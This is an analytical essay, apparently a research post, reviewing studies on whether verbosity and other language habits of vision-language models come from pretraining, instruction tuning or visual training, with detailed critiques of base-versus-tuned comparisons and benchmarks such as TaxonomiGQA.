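Models may be wordy because the raters or judges used in training prefer long replies. Ma and colleagues suspect this of MiniCPM-V, whose helpfulness training used feedback from AI. But 93% of its words were useless, and the figure was the same for XComposer and almost the same for LLaVA, which they list as having only supervised tuning. It is also unclear whether feedback from human raters would make replies longer or shorter. Jones and colleagues point out that if people prefer replies that follow Grice's maxims, their feedback should teach models to adapt to the listener.

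Perhaps no stage teaches models to consider what the listener can see and already knows. Producing words also takes effort for people but not for models. Wright and Suhr found that rewards based on the listener's estimated gaze worked much better than rewards based only on whether the listener succeeded. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), models penalized for each word learned to shorten their messages as a game went on, while the messages of models rewarded only for success grew by 7%. This shows that later training can supply a missing incentive, but not that the lack of that incentive made the descriptions long.

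The explanations make different predictions about models that researchers could build or find. In this table, the base model has been trained on images and captions but not instruction-tuned, since a text-only model couldn't see the target. Each row assumes that only its explanation applies.

| Explanation | Base model | Model tuned on short captions | Model without helpfulness training |
|---|---|---|---|
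| Exhaustive captions | Already long | Long again when a request differs from the tuning examples | Long |
| Dense instruction data | Short | Short | Long |
| Raters' or judges' taste | Short | Short, until helpfulness training | Short |
| No model of the listener | As long as the preceding text suggests, whatever the listener needs | Short, but ambiguous when objects are similar | Length still ignores what the listener needs |

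Finished models provide some evidence for the last two columns. XComposer and LLaVA-1.5 write long descriptions, which is evidence against raters as the cause of the length. The evidence from LLaVA-1.5 is weaker because its backbone was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

CogVLM-Grounding comes closest to a model tuned on short captions, because its tuning matched objects with phrases. Its descriptions contained few useless words, and 47% of the descriptions seemed to fit more than one object. The listener explanation predicts both this and the rise in ambiguity when LLaVA had to be brief. But CogVLM-Grounding differs from LLaVA in its backbone, size and image data as well as its tuning, so any of these could explain its results.

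A study of finished models can't fill in the base model column, so it can't test the prediction that would best separate the effect of captions from the effects of later training.

I think this evidence favors a mixture of causes, in which something in training makes long descriptions the default and a poor model of the listener explains why shortening them doesn't make them good.

### Resembling people and resembling each other

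Studies of finished models can support firm conclusions about how those models behave. For example, GPT-4o's descriptions failed 40% of the time, which matters to anyone building a robot that has to ask for "the red cup on the left". Researchers also use two kinds of resemblance to infer where a model's behaviour comes from, but neither is reliable.

First, a finished model may behave like a person, and a natural explanation is that it learned to do so from the huge amount of human text in pretraining. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared people with seven multimodal models. Both saw a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects on it, and chose, from four options, what one of the children would say. Some trials required the name of an object, some a choice between "mine" and "yours", and others a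 choice between "this one" and "that one".

People and five of the seven models did best on names and worst on "this one" and "that one". The models fell further behind people as the words got harder. On possessives, people scored 93% and the best model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 85.7%. On "this" and "that", people scored 83% and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 70.2%. When instructed to consider who was speaking and who owned what, the stronger models came close to people on possessives, but similar help with distance did little to improve scores on "this" and "that".

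The shared order of difficulty may reflect the task more than anyone's training. To choose "this one", a speaker has to work out whose view to take and then judge a distance. Any system that sometimes fails at these steps will do worse at this task than at naming a boat, wherever it learned the words. Dong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may have trained on more conversation, but leave the question open. If they are right, that conversation could have come from web text or from instruction tuning.

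Models can also become more like people without further training. When Jones and colleagues added instructions to be brief and use analogies, GPT-5's messages to human partners became about as long as people's. Partners took it for a human 59% of the time, up from 12%. GPT-5 must have learned to call a figure a "leaping dancer" during some stage of training, but we can't tell which from its messages. The resemblance was also limited, since pairs of people still understood each other better than people and GPT-5 did.

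The second kind is resemblance between models. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven leading models to choose at random between equivalent options, half of the time with images. They repeated each of 200 tasks 50 times and scored the spread of the answers:

randomness = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

K is the number of options and pₖ is the share of answers that went to option k. Equal shares give a score of 1, and always choosing the same option gives 0. A model that picks one of four options 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time scores about 0.12.

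None of the seven models chose evenly, and the language of the request strongly affected their choices. On the image tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.67 in English and 0.23 in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.07 in English and 0.47 in Chinese. In one task the models chose from four identical roses, one of them very slightly blurred. Kimi picked the second rose 37 times out of 50 in English, but in Chinese it split its choices almost evenly between the second and the third.

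Zheng and colleagues conclude that "language-conditioned pretraining priors" shape these choices. They compared seven models to find out whether the bias comes from pretraining or instruction tuning, but the comparison can't separate the two because all seven models had been through both. Instruction tuning could also produce the bias, since example answers and raters' preferences can differ between English and Chinese just as web text does. Their results give some reason to suspect the later stages, because the models that people rated as more capable tended to choose less randomly. The text-only study of sampling described earlier also supports this suspicion.

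Agreement between models is imperfect evidence for pretraining, because they share more than web text. Developers also train models on one another's outputs, as they did with Vicuna and Qwen3-VL, so a habit that began in one company's post-training could turn up in another company's model. For long descriptions, the evidence of agreement is also limited, because the three repeated-game studies from 2026 all tested versions of GPT-5 and so mostly confirm one another's findings about a single family of models.

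## Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Many developers of open models release the base model alongside the tuned one, so researchers can give both the same test. The two models share the same pretraining, so any real difference between them must come from post-training. If both differ from people in the same way, the behaviour was probably there before post-training.

A matched pair can't show which part of post-training made the difference. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models, for example, went through both instruction tuning and helpfulness training. The base model may also have learned some assistant habits from mid-training or from synthetic text in its pretraining data. The comparison then misses whatever both models learned from that data.

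All the experiments described here used only text, although some of the models, including GPT-4o and most of the Gemma 3 family, also accept images.

### How tuning changes a model's writing

The best-known comparison is *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024). The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from academic papers to television scripts. They gave each model the first passage, had it write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's second passage. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 at two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

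They counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to distinguish kinds of writing. Three of them show the pattern well:

- **Present participial clauses**, such as "leaning on his agility" in an account of a fight. The tuned models used them two to five times as often as people.
- **Nominalizations**, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction". The tuned models used them 1.5 to 2 times as often as people.
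- **Agentless passives**, such as "the window was broken", which leave out who did it. GPT-4o used them about half as often as people.

On all three, the base Llama models were closer to people. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so only the Llama results isolate the effect of tuning.

Tuning also changed the models' style more than size did. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to identify from these features which of seven sources, the six models or a person, had written a text. It was right 66% of the time, and most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same kind of model, such as the two tuned Llamas, even though one is almost nine times larger than the other.

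The tuned models also overused certain words. The larger tuned Llama used "palpable" 47 times as often as people did, and "camaraderie" 24 times as often. The base models overused words mostly by accident. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in a single text.

The base models' writing still differed from human writing. A classifier that could consider combinations of features usually distinguished a model's text from human text at least 93% of the time. A simpler one that could only add the features up was right about 75% of the time on the base Llamas, and much more often on the other models. So the base models used most features about as often as people but combined them differently. All four Llamas also joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did, and used words like "barely" less often.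 The base and tuned versions share these two habits, so the habits probably come from before post-training.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* describes a similar experiment with a much larger, 405-billion-parameter Llama. The base version imitated English texts better than any other model in the study. On average, its imitations differed in style from the originals about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. The tuned version failed completely on some texts, and its failed imitations all had much the same style, however different the originals were.

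These results make post-training a more likely source of the long descriptions that Ma and colleagues found in multimodal models. Tuned models write prose dense with nouns and added detail, and a three-sentence description of a black dog has the same features. This is only a resemblance, though, because none of the models in these results was describing an image.

### Comparisons that aren't matched pairs

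Some newer studies are harder to interpret because they compare models that differ in more than tuning. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) studied five registers (varieties of language suited to particular situations): conversation, academic writing, instructions, fiction and news. They described a situation to the model and asked for a suitable text, without giving it a human passage to continue. They tested seven tuned models and left out base models, which tend not to follow such instructions.

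All seven models overused participial clauses and nominalizations in every register, except the two Qwen models in fiction. So these habits don't depend on the continuation task that Reinhart and colleagues used. Nieth and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning causes some of the difference from human writing. They point out that Apertus 70B, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human writing in four of the five registers than Llama 3.3 70B, tuned on more than 10 million. But this is weak evidence, because the two models also had different pretraining.

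*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared six base models from 2023 with six newer tuned models. Each model wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles, given the headline and the first three words. The researchers analyzed every sentence with a detailed hand-built grammar of English, then measured how varied the constructions and types of words were. They used Zheng and colleagues' formula for randomness, but without dividing by the logarithm of the number of options. The result is higher when a text uses more types and uses them more evenly.

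People used the most varied constructions, and the newer models used the least varied. The older base models used more varied types of words than people did, while the newer models were again less varied. The journalists' writing hardly changed between the two periods, so changes in the news are unlikely to explain the difference.

Tuning is one of several possible explanations. The newer models come from partly different families, and many trained on more than ten times as much text. They also received instructions to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of two or three sentences, whereas the older models simply continued the text.

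Mistral 7B, which appears in both generations, comes closest to a matched pair. Its average sentence grew from 18.4 to 25.9 tokens, and the share of sentences with 15 tokens or fewer fell from 38% to 4%. The journalists averaged about 22 tokens per sentence in both periods. Tuning may have caused some of the change, but the developers had also updated the model, and a limit of two or three sentences could encourage any writer to put more into each one.

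### When tuned models are closer to people

Base models don't always resemble people more closely than their tuned versions do. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, the study of how often models repeat the previous speaker's sentence structures, used everyday English conversations in which models had replaced one of the speakers. It also compared 1,901 of each model's replies with what the person had originally said.

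In the raw count of repeated patterns, base models were at or slightly above the human level, and all eight tuned models were clearly above it. With the amount of structure in the replies held constant, the tuned models were closer to people than the base models were. The base models' odds of reusing a given pattern were 2.0 to 2.5 times those of people, while the tuned models' odds were at most 1.7 times those of people, and three of the eight did not differ detectably from people.

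In all sixteen models, base and tuned, the previous turn affected rare patterns more than common ones, as psychologists also find in people. Even the smallest base models showed this difference, so it probably comes from pretraining.

Reading times also give mixed results. People read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict, and researchers measure this difficulty by surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

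A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) compared how well surprisals from base and tuned models matched people's reading times. They first predicted the times from word length and frequency, then measured how much each model's surprisals improved the prediction.

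The models are old now, and the effect of tuning depended on the family. With plain surprisal, tuning improved the match in all four comparisons for Falcon and in four of six for Llama 2, but worsened it for GPT-3.5. With two related measures of the model's uncertainty before the word, tuning worsened the match for Llama 2 in ten of twelve comparisons.

Kuribayashi and colleagues' case against tuning relies more on a trend among base models, in which those that predict text less well usually match reading times better. Tuning made most of the models worse at predicting ordinary text, yet in 32 of 34 results the tuned models matched reading times less well than this trend predicts. But the trend mostly reflects differences in size between base models, and it may not apply to large models that predict ordinary text poorly because they have learned to write as assistants.

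*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) also reports that tuning did not generally improve how well models match human reading times. For half of the models tested, it made no difference or made the match worse.

### The two models can't easily answer the same question

All these comparisons require both models to do the same task, which is hard to arrange because base models often don't follow instructions. If researchers change the prompt until the base model does the task, they can't be sure whether a difference comes from the training or from the prompt.

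Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) documented this problem unusually well in *The Grounding Gap*, a study of how models connect abstract words to experience. In an earlier psychological experiment, people read words like "justice" and listed the properties, situations or associations that came to mind. A person might connect "art" with a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe.

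The researchers gave 293 such words to 21 tuned models and asked for four properties each time. They sorted the answers into four categories: things people sense or do, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. For each category, they calculated how well the model's share of answers for each word correlated with people's share, and then averaged the four correlations. GPT-5.4, for example, scored

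(0.332 + 0.258 + 0.400 + 0.213) / 4 = 0.30

The best of the 21 models reached a correlation of about 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the best model scored 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people. Models relied heavily on verbal associations and seldom mentioned emotions, and larger models were no better.

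The models did much better when asked to rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, color or other dimensions. The best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people. So the models have much of this knowledge but don't use it as people do when they answer freely.

To find out whether this came from tuning, Chlapanis and colleagues turned to base models. With the original prompt, which contained one worked example, they couldn't read more than half of the base models' outputs as lists of four properties. They therefore used three examples, such as "sympathy" followed by "hug, friends, joy, sun", and left the last list for the model to complete. The larger Gemma 3 base models still didn't produce usable lists, so only two pairs remained:

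| Model | Prompt | Verbal associations (%) | Emotions and internal states (%) | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 26.0 | 32.5 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | chat, 1 example | 41.4 | 22.7 | 0.270 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | chat, 3 examples | 43.1 | 20.9 | 0.309 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | completion, 3 examples | 41.9 | 17.1 | 0.369 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | completion, 3 examples | 42.1 | 23.9 | 0.411 |
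| Qwen3 8B, tuned | chat, 1 example | 39.6 | 15.9 | 0.373 |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned | chat, 3 examples | 45.8 | 17.7 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned | completion, 3 examples | 44.0 | 17.6 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | completion, 3 examples | 48.9 | 22.5 | 0.453 |

In the chat format, special markers show the model where the user's request ends and its reply begins. In the completion format, the model continues a text.

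Both base models were closer to people than their tuned versions in every format, but the size of the difference depended on the prompt. The Gemma base model led by 0.141 when each model got its usual format, with one example for the tuned model, but by only 0.042 when both got the same completion prompt. About 70% of the apparent effect of tuning on Gemma therefore came from the prompt. For Qwen, switching to the same completion prompt widened the base model's lead from 0.080 to 0.094.

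Giving both models the same prompt could also make them look less alike. With their usual formats, the base Gemma model mentioned emotions and internal states 23.9% of the time and the tuned one 22.7%. With the same completion prompt, the gap grew to nearly 7 percentage points.

Even this gap may not come from tuning. When Chlapanis and colleagues chose the two added examples to emphasize one category, the base models' answers moved towards that category by about 6 to 8 percentage points, and the tuned models' answers moved by about 3 to 4. In the matched format, the gaps between base and tuned models in emotions and internal states were 6.8 points for Gemma and 4.9 for Qwen. Different examples might have removed these gaps or made them much larger.

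The finding about verbal associations is more secure. The base models gave more of them than people did, by 16 and 23 points, well beyond the shifts the examples caused. The tuned models gave about as many as the base models or slightly fewer, so this habit probably comes from pretraining.

The same problem affects studies in which models continue human writing. Nieth and colleagues object that the passage already contains the patterns of its register, so the task mainly tests pretraining. Base models also seem to follow the text they are given more closely than tuned models do, as with the examples in *The Grounding Gap* and the grammatical patterns in conversation. A base Llama that continues a human passage in a human style may just be better at copying than the tuned model.

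The tuned Llamas received the same passages and still departed from them, so tuning probably changed how they wrote. But the results don't show that pretraining gave the base models a humanlike style of their own. A base model can write in many styles and has no single default style to compare with the tuned model's.

### Making the comparison fairer

The simplest remedy is to give both models the same format. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this with 120 pairs of base and tuned models, which predicted about 10,000 decisions people had made in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, and in simpler repeated games. When each model had its usual format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 when both had plain text, and to 5.3 to 1 when both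 had the chat format.

Format therefore exaggerated the base models' advantage but didn't create it. The advantage also depended on the task, since tuned models were better at predicting choices in games played once and in simple lotteries. These results concern decisions, not wording, but researchers could use the same design to study language. Other researchers have compared matched pairs and found that some cognitive biases are stronger after tuning.

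When both models are tested in the same format, one of them is always in an unfamiliar setting. People seldom use a tuned model without its chat format, so a plain-text test may not show much about how the assistant they know behaves. The chat format causes a different problem for base models. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, found that a base Llama tended not to write a poem unless they marked the turns of a user and an assistant. With those turns marked, a base model may be imitating assistants from its training data, which could make it look more like a tuned model than it usually would.

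The wording of an instruction also affects a model's style. *Benchmark* gave GPT-3.5 Turbo either a short instruction or the long one that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. With the long instruction, the model's style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with the short one. If only the tuned model receives an instruction, that instruction could therefore account for much of the difference in style between it and the base model.

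### Reading probabilities

Researchers can often test a model without asking it a question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model can distinguish a grammatical sentence, such as "Every child has studied", from an ungrammatical one, such as "Every child have studied". The direct way is to check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. The other is to ask the model which sentence is better English.

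Measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking it questions. The more a question differed from ordinary next-word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with its probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Five of their six models were already tuned, and base models have had even less practice at answering questions. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) similarly argues that small models may fail because of a task's extra demands.

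This method needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. OpenAI withdrew this access for one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. With open models, researchers can even compare internal states, which also doesn't require the model to produce an answer.

The probabilities a model assigns to words still depend on the prompt. Marklová and colleagues took poems that a model had written and remeasured the probability of each word after changing the request. Asking the model to rate a poem instead of writing one changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as rewording the request to write. The effect was strongest at the start of the poem, so it would especially affect a study of short phrases.

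The method can also give confident numbers when the model expected something else entirely. Shapira and colleagues calculated the chance of acceptance from the probabilities of the possible answers:

P(accept) = p("accept") / [p("accept") + p("reject")]

Suppose a base model gives "accept" a probability of 0.0003 and "reject" 0.0001. The formula gives 75% for "accept", although the model put almost all of its probability on other words. Shapira and colleagues therefore excluded pairs in which either model gave the listed answers less than 80% of its probability on average. When the researchers wrote the prompts in more natural language, base models gave the answers too little probability for the results to be usable.

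Long and short descriptions are especially hard to compare this way, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a description of two tokens would have a probability of 0.25, and one of 30 tokens about one in a billion. The short description would be more probable even if the model usually wrote long ones. A better measure is how likely the model is to stop after "black dog" instead of adding another detail.

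### Varying the examples and matching the settings

If base models need examples, researchers can try several sets of examples and report how much the results vary. In a study like *The Grounding Gap*, some sets could emphasize emotions and others verbal associations. A difference between base and tuned models is more convincing if it is clearly larger than the differences in results between sets.

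Averaging over several sets of examples takes much more computing. Chlapanis and colleagues collected ten lists for each of 293 words, or 2,930 lists per model, and five sets of examples would raise that to 14,650. Averaging also doesn't make the examples neutral, because if people wrote all of them, the examples could still pull the base model towards human answers more than they pull the tuned one. For referring expressions, the sets would also need to vary in length.

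Researchers should also match the settings that control how a model chooses its words. The most important is temperature, which determines how much randomness goes into each choice. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token. The *Benchmark* study found no systematic effect of temperature on style, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception when it continued a text. It imitated human style very well at a temperature of 1, but at 0 it ranked second to last among all the models and settings.

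The same temperature can still suit one model better than another. A low setting can make a model repeat one sentence or paragraph indefinitely, as happened with some models in Czech. Raising the temperature for the base model alone would avoid this, but it could also make its language more varied for reasons unrelated to training. Testing both models at several temperatures is safest, but it again multiplies the work.

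Researchers need to take the same care with length limits. The study of grammatical patterns in conversation stopped every model after 40 tokens but set no limit for people. Tuned models learn when to end a reply, whereas a base model may finish its description and go on to another question. If researchers cut both off after a fixed number of tokens, the cutoff may determine how long the base model's descriptions appear to be. They could instead end each description at the first line break, if the examples in the prompt also end there.

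## Comparing a language model before and after it learns to see

Researchers can also compare a language model with the multimodal model that developers built on it. The difference between the two should show what the model gained or lost by learning from images. Since the original model can't process images, researchers have to compare the two on text-only tests. These tests can show whether visual training changed the model's language in general, but not how the model describes images. For example, they wouldn't detect the change if training on detailed captions made a model long-winded only about images.

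Trott's *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* gives the usual argument from cognitive science for expecting some change when a language model learns to see: people's sense of what "cat" means comes partly from cats they have met, while a text-only model has only the words that appear around "cat".

Earlier studies mostly found little benefit, though. Qin and colleagues review them before comparing seven pairs of models themselves. An early multimodal model called FLAVA gained about 8 points on a set of language tasks, but the researchers had fine-tuned it for the evaluation. Molmo did worse than its backbone, Qwen2, on text benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Such losses were more common than gains. Studies of narrower questions, such as how models represent grammatical categories, found no substantial differences.

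### Turning questions about pictures into questions about categories

Qin and colleagues looked for an effect of visual training on category knowledge, because members of a category often look alike. They started from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. Each photograph comes with a list of its objects, their properties and how they relate, which the researchers used templates to turn into a written description. They then replaced the object in each question with broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. "Are there any dogs?" became a question about canines, then mammals, vertebrates and animals. To answer, a model has to read in the description that, for example, a dog is on a surfboard, and apply what it knows about dogs.

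The resulting dataset, TaxonomiGQA, has 29,604 original questions. Each has four variants that replace the object with something absent from the scene, such as fruit, which brings the total to 148,020. A model gets credit only if it answers all five questions in a set correctly, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

The study reports three scores. Suppose a model answers correctly about dogs, canines, mammals and vertebrates but not about animals. Its overall accuracy is four out of five. Conditional accuracy covers only the broader categories, and only when the model got the original question, about dogs, right, so here it is three out of four. Hierarchical consistency requires every answer in the chain to be correct, so the model gets zero.

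In six of the seven pairs, the multimodal model did better than its text model. Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo gained the most, and LLaVA-1.5 was the exception. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2026) used a simpler method, replacing the picture in each question with the name of the object. According to Qin and colleagues, this paper supports the finding, since most of its multimodal models improved on four of five text-only benchmarks.

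At least three of the seven multimodal models had trained on GQA, so they might have memorized the answers. But they got only 49% to 60% of the original questions right without the scene description, compared with 89% to 99% with it. Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, which gained most, had not trained on GQA.

The strict scoring can still reward a model for favouring "no". In 40% of the sets, the right answer to all five questions is "no", because the original question gives the object a property it lacks, such as asking about a white dog when the dog is brown. A model that always said "no" would therefore get an overall accuracy of 40% and a conditional accuracy of 100%. The multimodal models clearly didn't just say "no" every time, or they would have failed many of the original questions. But some of their advantage could come from a greater tendency to say "no".

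### Having knowledge and using it

Qin and colleagues considered two explanations for the gains. Visual training may have changed the information about categories stored in the models, or only how well the models use that information.

They first asked direct questions, such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?", about 276 pairs of concepts, again with four false alternatives for each. The two models in most pairs had close scores, but the base Llama models were the exception.

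The researchers also compared how the models organize concepts. A language model has a vector for each word in its vocabulary, which it uses to calculate how likely that word is to come next. They transformed these vectors to bring out the hierarchy of categories, then measured how similar each concept was to every other. These similarities correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 between each text model and its multimodal counterpart. The text and multimodal models also matched WordNet's hierarchy about equally well, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.43. The two lowest correlations between counterparts were for Qwen2.5 and Molmo, which had the largest gains in the task, so small changes in organization may still matter.

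A third test measured whether a model's initial vector for a word is closer to the vectors for the word's categories than to those for unrelated concepts. No multimodal model did better than its text model, and Qwen2.5-VL did slightly worse.

These results favor the second explanation, but the last two tests cover only the vectors at the model's input and output. Only the direct questions could reveal new knowledge in the layers between.

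Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* that category knowledge can come from text. They joined a language model to an image encoder trained without any text, and trained only the connector between them. The training questions were about specific things, such as whether a picture contained a koala, and never mentioned broader categories. The model still did better than chance at identifying whether a new picture contained an animal.

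However, the images paired with related words had to be related to each other. When Xu and colleagues taught the connector to match "cardinal" with pictures of hummus and "parrot" with pictures of bandages, the model no longer recognized either as a bird. It still recognized them as birds when the pictures were swapped only within a category, so that "cardinal" went with eagles. The model was therefore not just applying a rule that anything called a cardinal is a bird.

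To test the second explanation, Qin and colleagues examined the internal states of the two Qwen2.5 models as they answered questions. They used only sets in which every answer was "no", so that a difference between "yes" and "no" couldn't affect the results. If the scene mentioned a dog and the question asked about mammals, for example, they measured how similar the model's internal states for "dog" and "mammal" were, compared with those for "dog" and an unrelated category. In most layers, the model was more likely to answer correctly when the similarity was greater, and this link was often stronger in the multimodal model.

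Qin and colleagues then took each model's final internal state for each question, reduced it to two dimensions and drew the line that best separated questions about the right category from those about a wrong one. The study's project page, *Vision and Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge*, gives an error of 0.36 for the multimodal model and 0.52 for the text model. This suggests that the multimodal model distinguishes the two kinds of question more clearly, although the text model could also separate them in dimensions the analysis discarded. The researchers acknowledge that this does not show that the difference in internal states caused the better answers.

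They also asked whether pictures were responsible. Horses look much like other equines, whereas vertebrates have few visible features in common, so training on images should help more with "equine" than with "vertebrate". Visual similarity did predict the multimodal model's accuracy (coefficient 0.52, standard error 0.19), but it did not significantly predict the text model's (coefficient 0.23, standard error 0.17). The difference between the coefficients is 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.25 if we treat the two estimates as independent, which is too uncertain to show that visual similarity is more strongly related to accuracy in the multimodal model.

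### Learning to see or learning to answer

A larger problem is that many of the multimodal models had also received new instruction tuning. Molmo is the clearest case. Its developers started with the base version of Qwen2 and trained it both to process images and to answer requests. Qwen2 may have done worse than Molmo simply because base models are bad at answering questions.

Qin and colleagues' second dataset helps here, because they published its scores for every model. It tests whether a model applies an invented property to members of a category, with questions like "Given that all birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The scores are percentages:

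| Text model → multimodal model | Instruction-tuned? | Text model | Multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 → Llama 3.2 Vision | neither | 50 | 68 |
| Qwen2 → Molmo | multimodal only | 60 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct → Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct | both | 51 | 50 |
| Mistral Instruct → LLaVA-NeXT | both | 69 | 78 |
| Qwen2 Instruct → LLaVA-OneVision | both | 84 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct → Qwen2.5-VL Instruct | both | 78 | 83 |
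| Vicuna → LLaVA-1.5 | both | 50 | 74 |

Molmo scored 21 points higher than base Qwen2, but Qwen2 Instruct, which was trained only on text, scored 24 points higher than the same base model. Text-only post-training was therefore enough to produce a gain as large as Molmo's, so image training isn't needed to explain that gain.

Comparing two tuned models is only partly better. LLaVA-1.5, for example, had been trained on many short-answer questions that Vicuna had not seen. Vicuna's 50% is about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time, so LLaVA-1.5's improvement over it may come more from practice at answering questions than from knowledge of birds.

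### The Llama pair

The base Llama models avoid this problem because neither had been instruction-tuned. The result seems to hold for them too, since the multimodal version did better on TaxonomiGQA and scored 18 points higher on the invented properties.

However, the language model can't have learned this from images. According to Meta's announcement of these models, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company trained an image encoder and added layers but "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters". The added layers bring in information from an image and have no effect without one, so the two base models should give the same answers on a text-only test.

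With about 4,000 questions, chance can't explain a gap of 18 points. The most likely cause is some difference in how the researchers ran the two models, perhaps in the software or the exact form of the prompt. Whatever the cause, its effect was large enough to produce most of the gains in the table. The multimodal base model also gained little from the photographs themselves. It answered 63% of the original questions correctly when Qin and colleagues showed it the photographs instead of the descriptions, and 60% when it had neither.

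Both Llama pairs are among the six in which the multimodal model did better on TaxonomiGQA. In the other four, the multimodal model had new instruction tuning. The study shows that multimodal models often do better on this task, but I don't think it shows that learning to see improved their use of category knowledge.

The Llama case also shows that a model can learn to see without any change to its language weights. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that about 50 million trained parameters were enough for a frozen text-only model with 743 billion parameters to score 71.4% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. Without an image, such a model writes exactly as it did before. If it describes pictures at length, either the language model already tended to write long descriptions or the added parameters have learned to make it do so.

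### The same text with and without pictures

Multimodal models also train on more text than their backbones, because images come with captions, questions and answers. Qin and colleagues suggest controlling for this by training a language model on that text alone. *More Than Seeing* describes a similar experiment with native multimodal models. The researchers trained pairs of models at six sizes, on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair received images, and the other received blank filler in their place. All were base models, so instruction tuning couldn't affect the comparison.

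They measured the effect of the images by the change in loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better:

gap = (loss without images − loss with images) / loss with images

On ordinary text, the gap never exceeded about 0.13% in either direction and averaged almost exactly zero. Average scores on 15 general language benchmarks were also close. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result from a different experiment, where adding visual data to a fixed amount of text barely changed how well models predicted text.

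Training with images did help with some text-only questions about space. The largest model trained with images scored 44.25% on a set of spatial tasks, while its partner trained without them scored 39.87%. On one task, which requires a plan for stacking blocks, the scores were 27.6% and 21.0%. But the advantage varied a lot with model size. It was only about 1.2 points for two of the smaller models, and at one size there was none. It's unclear how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the same models again.

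Adding vision to an existing language model may not bring even this benefit. *A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) compared tuned Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with the multimodal models built on them. Each model read computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in random order, and had to say how many of each shape it would produce. This is easy for someone who can picture the result. The multimodal models did no better than the text models, and all of them did much worse with the code than the multimodal models did with the finished drawing.

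Singh and colleagues also used linear probes to recover the number of shapes from the models' internal states, and the probes worked about equally well on text and multimodal models. They then trained a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model to produce, from the code alone, the internal states it would have if it saw the drawing. The model got better at counting, even for drawings with more shapes than it had trained on, although counting was never mentioned in the training. So text-only tasks can benefit from vision, but the usual training doesn't seem to produce that benefit in these models.

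The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that visual training generally helps a model use its existing knowledge, especially because Qwen2.5 was one of the families that improved most on TaxonomiGQA. One possible explanation is that visual instruction tuning trains a model to answer questions about described scenes, but not to work out shapes from coordinates.

*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) found that models learned more from images of documents than from text extracted from the same documents. Page images preserve figures, equations and layout, so the models may have benefited from a more complete version of the document rather than from seeing objects in the world.

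The near-zero gap on ordinary text is probably the most useful result for researchers interested in how models phrase things, because it suggests that images themselves do little to change a model's prose. But two models can predict text equally well on average and still write differently, and these studies measured prediction and correct answers, not grammatical habits or the length of descriptions. Researchers could test for such differences using written scenes like those in TaxonomiGQA. For example, they could give both models a scene with three dogs and ask them to describe one so that another reader could pick it out. The scenes would have to be new, because Qin and colleagues left out any with two objects of the same name.

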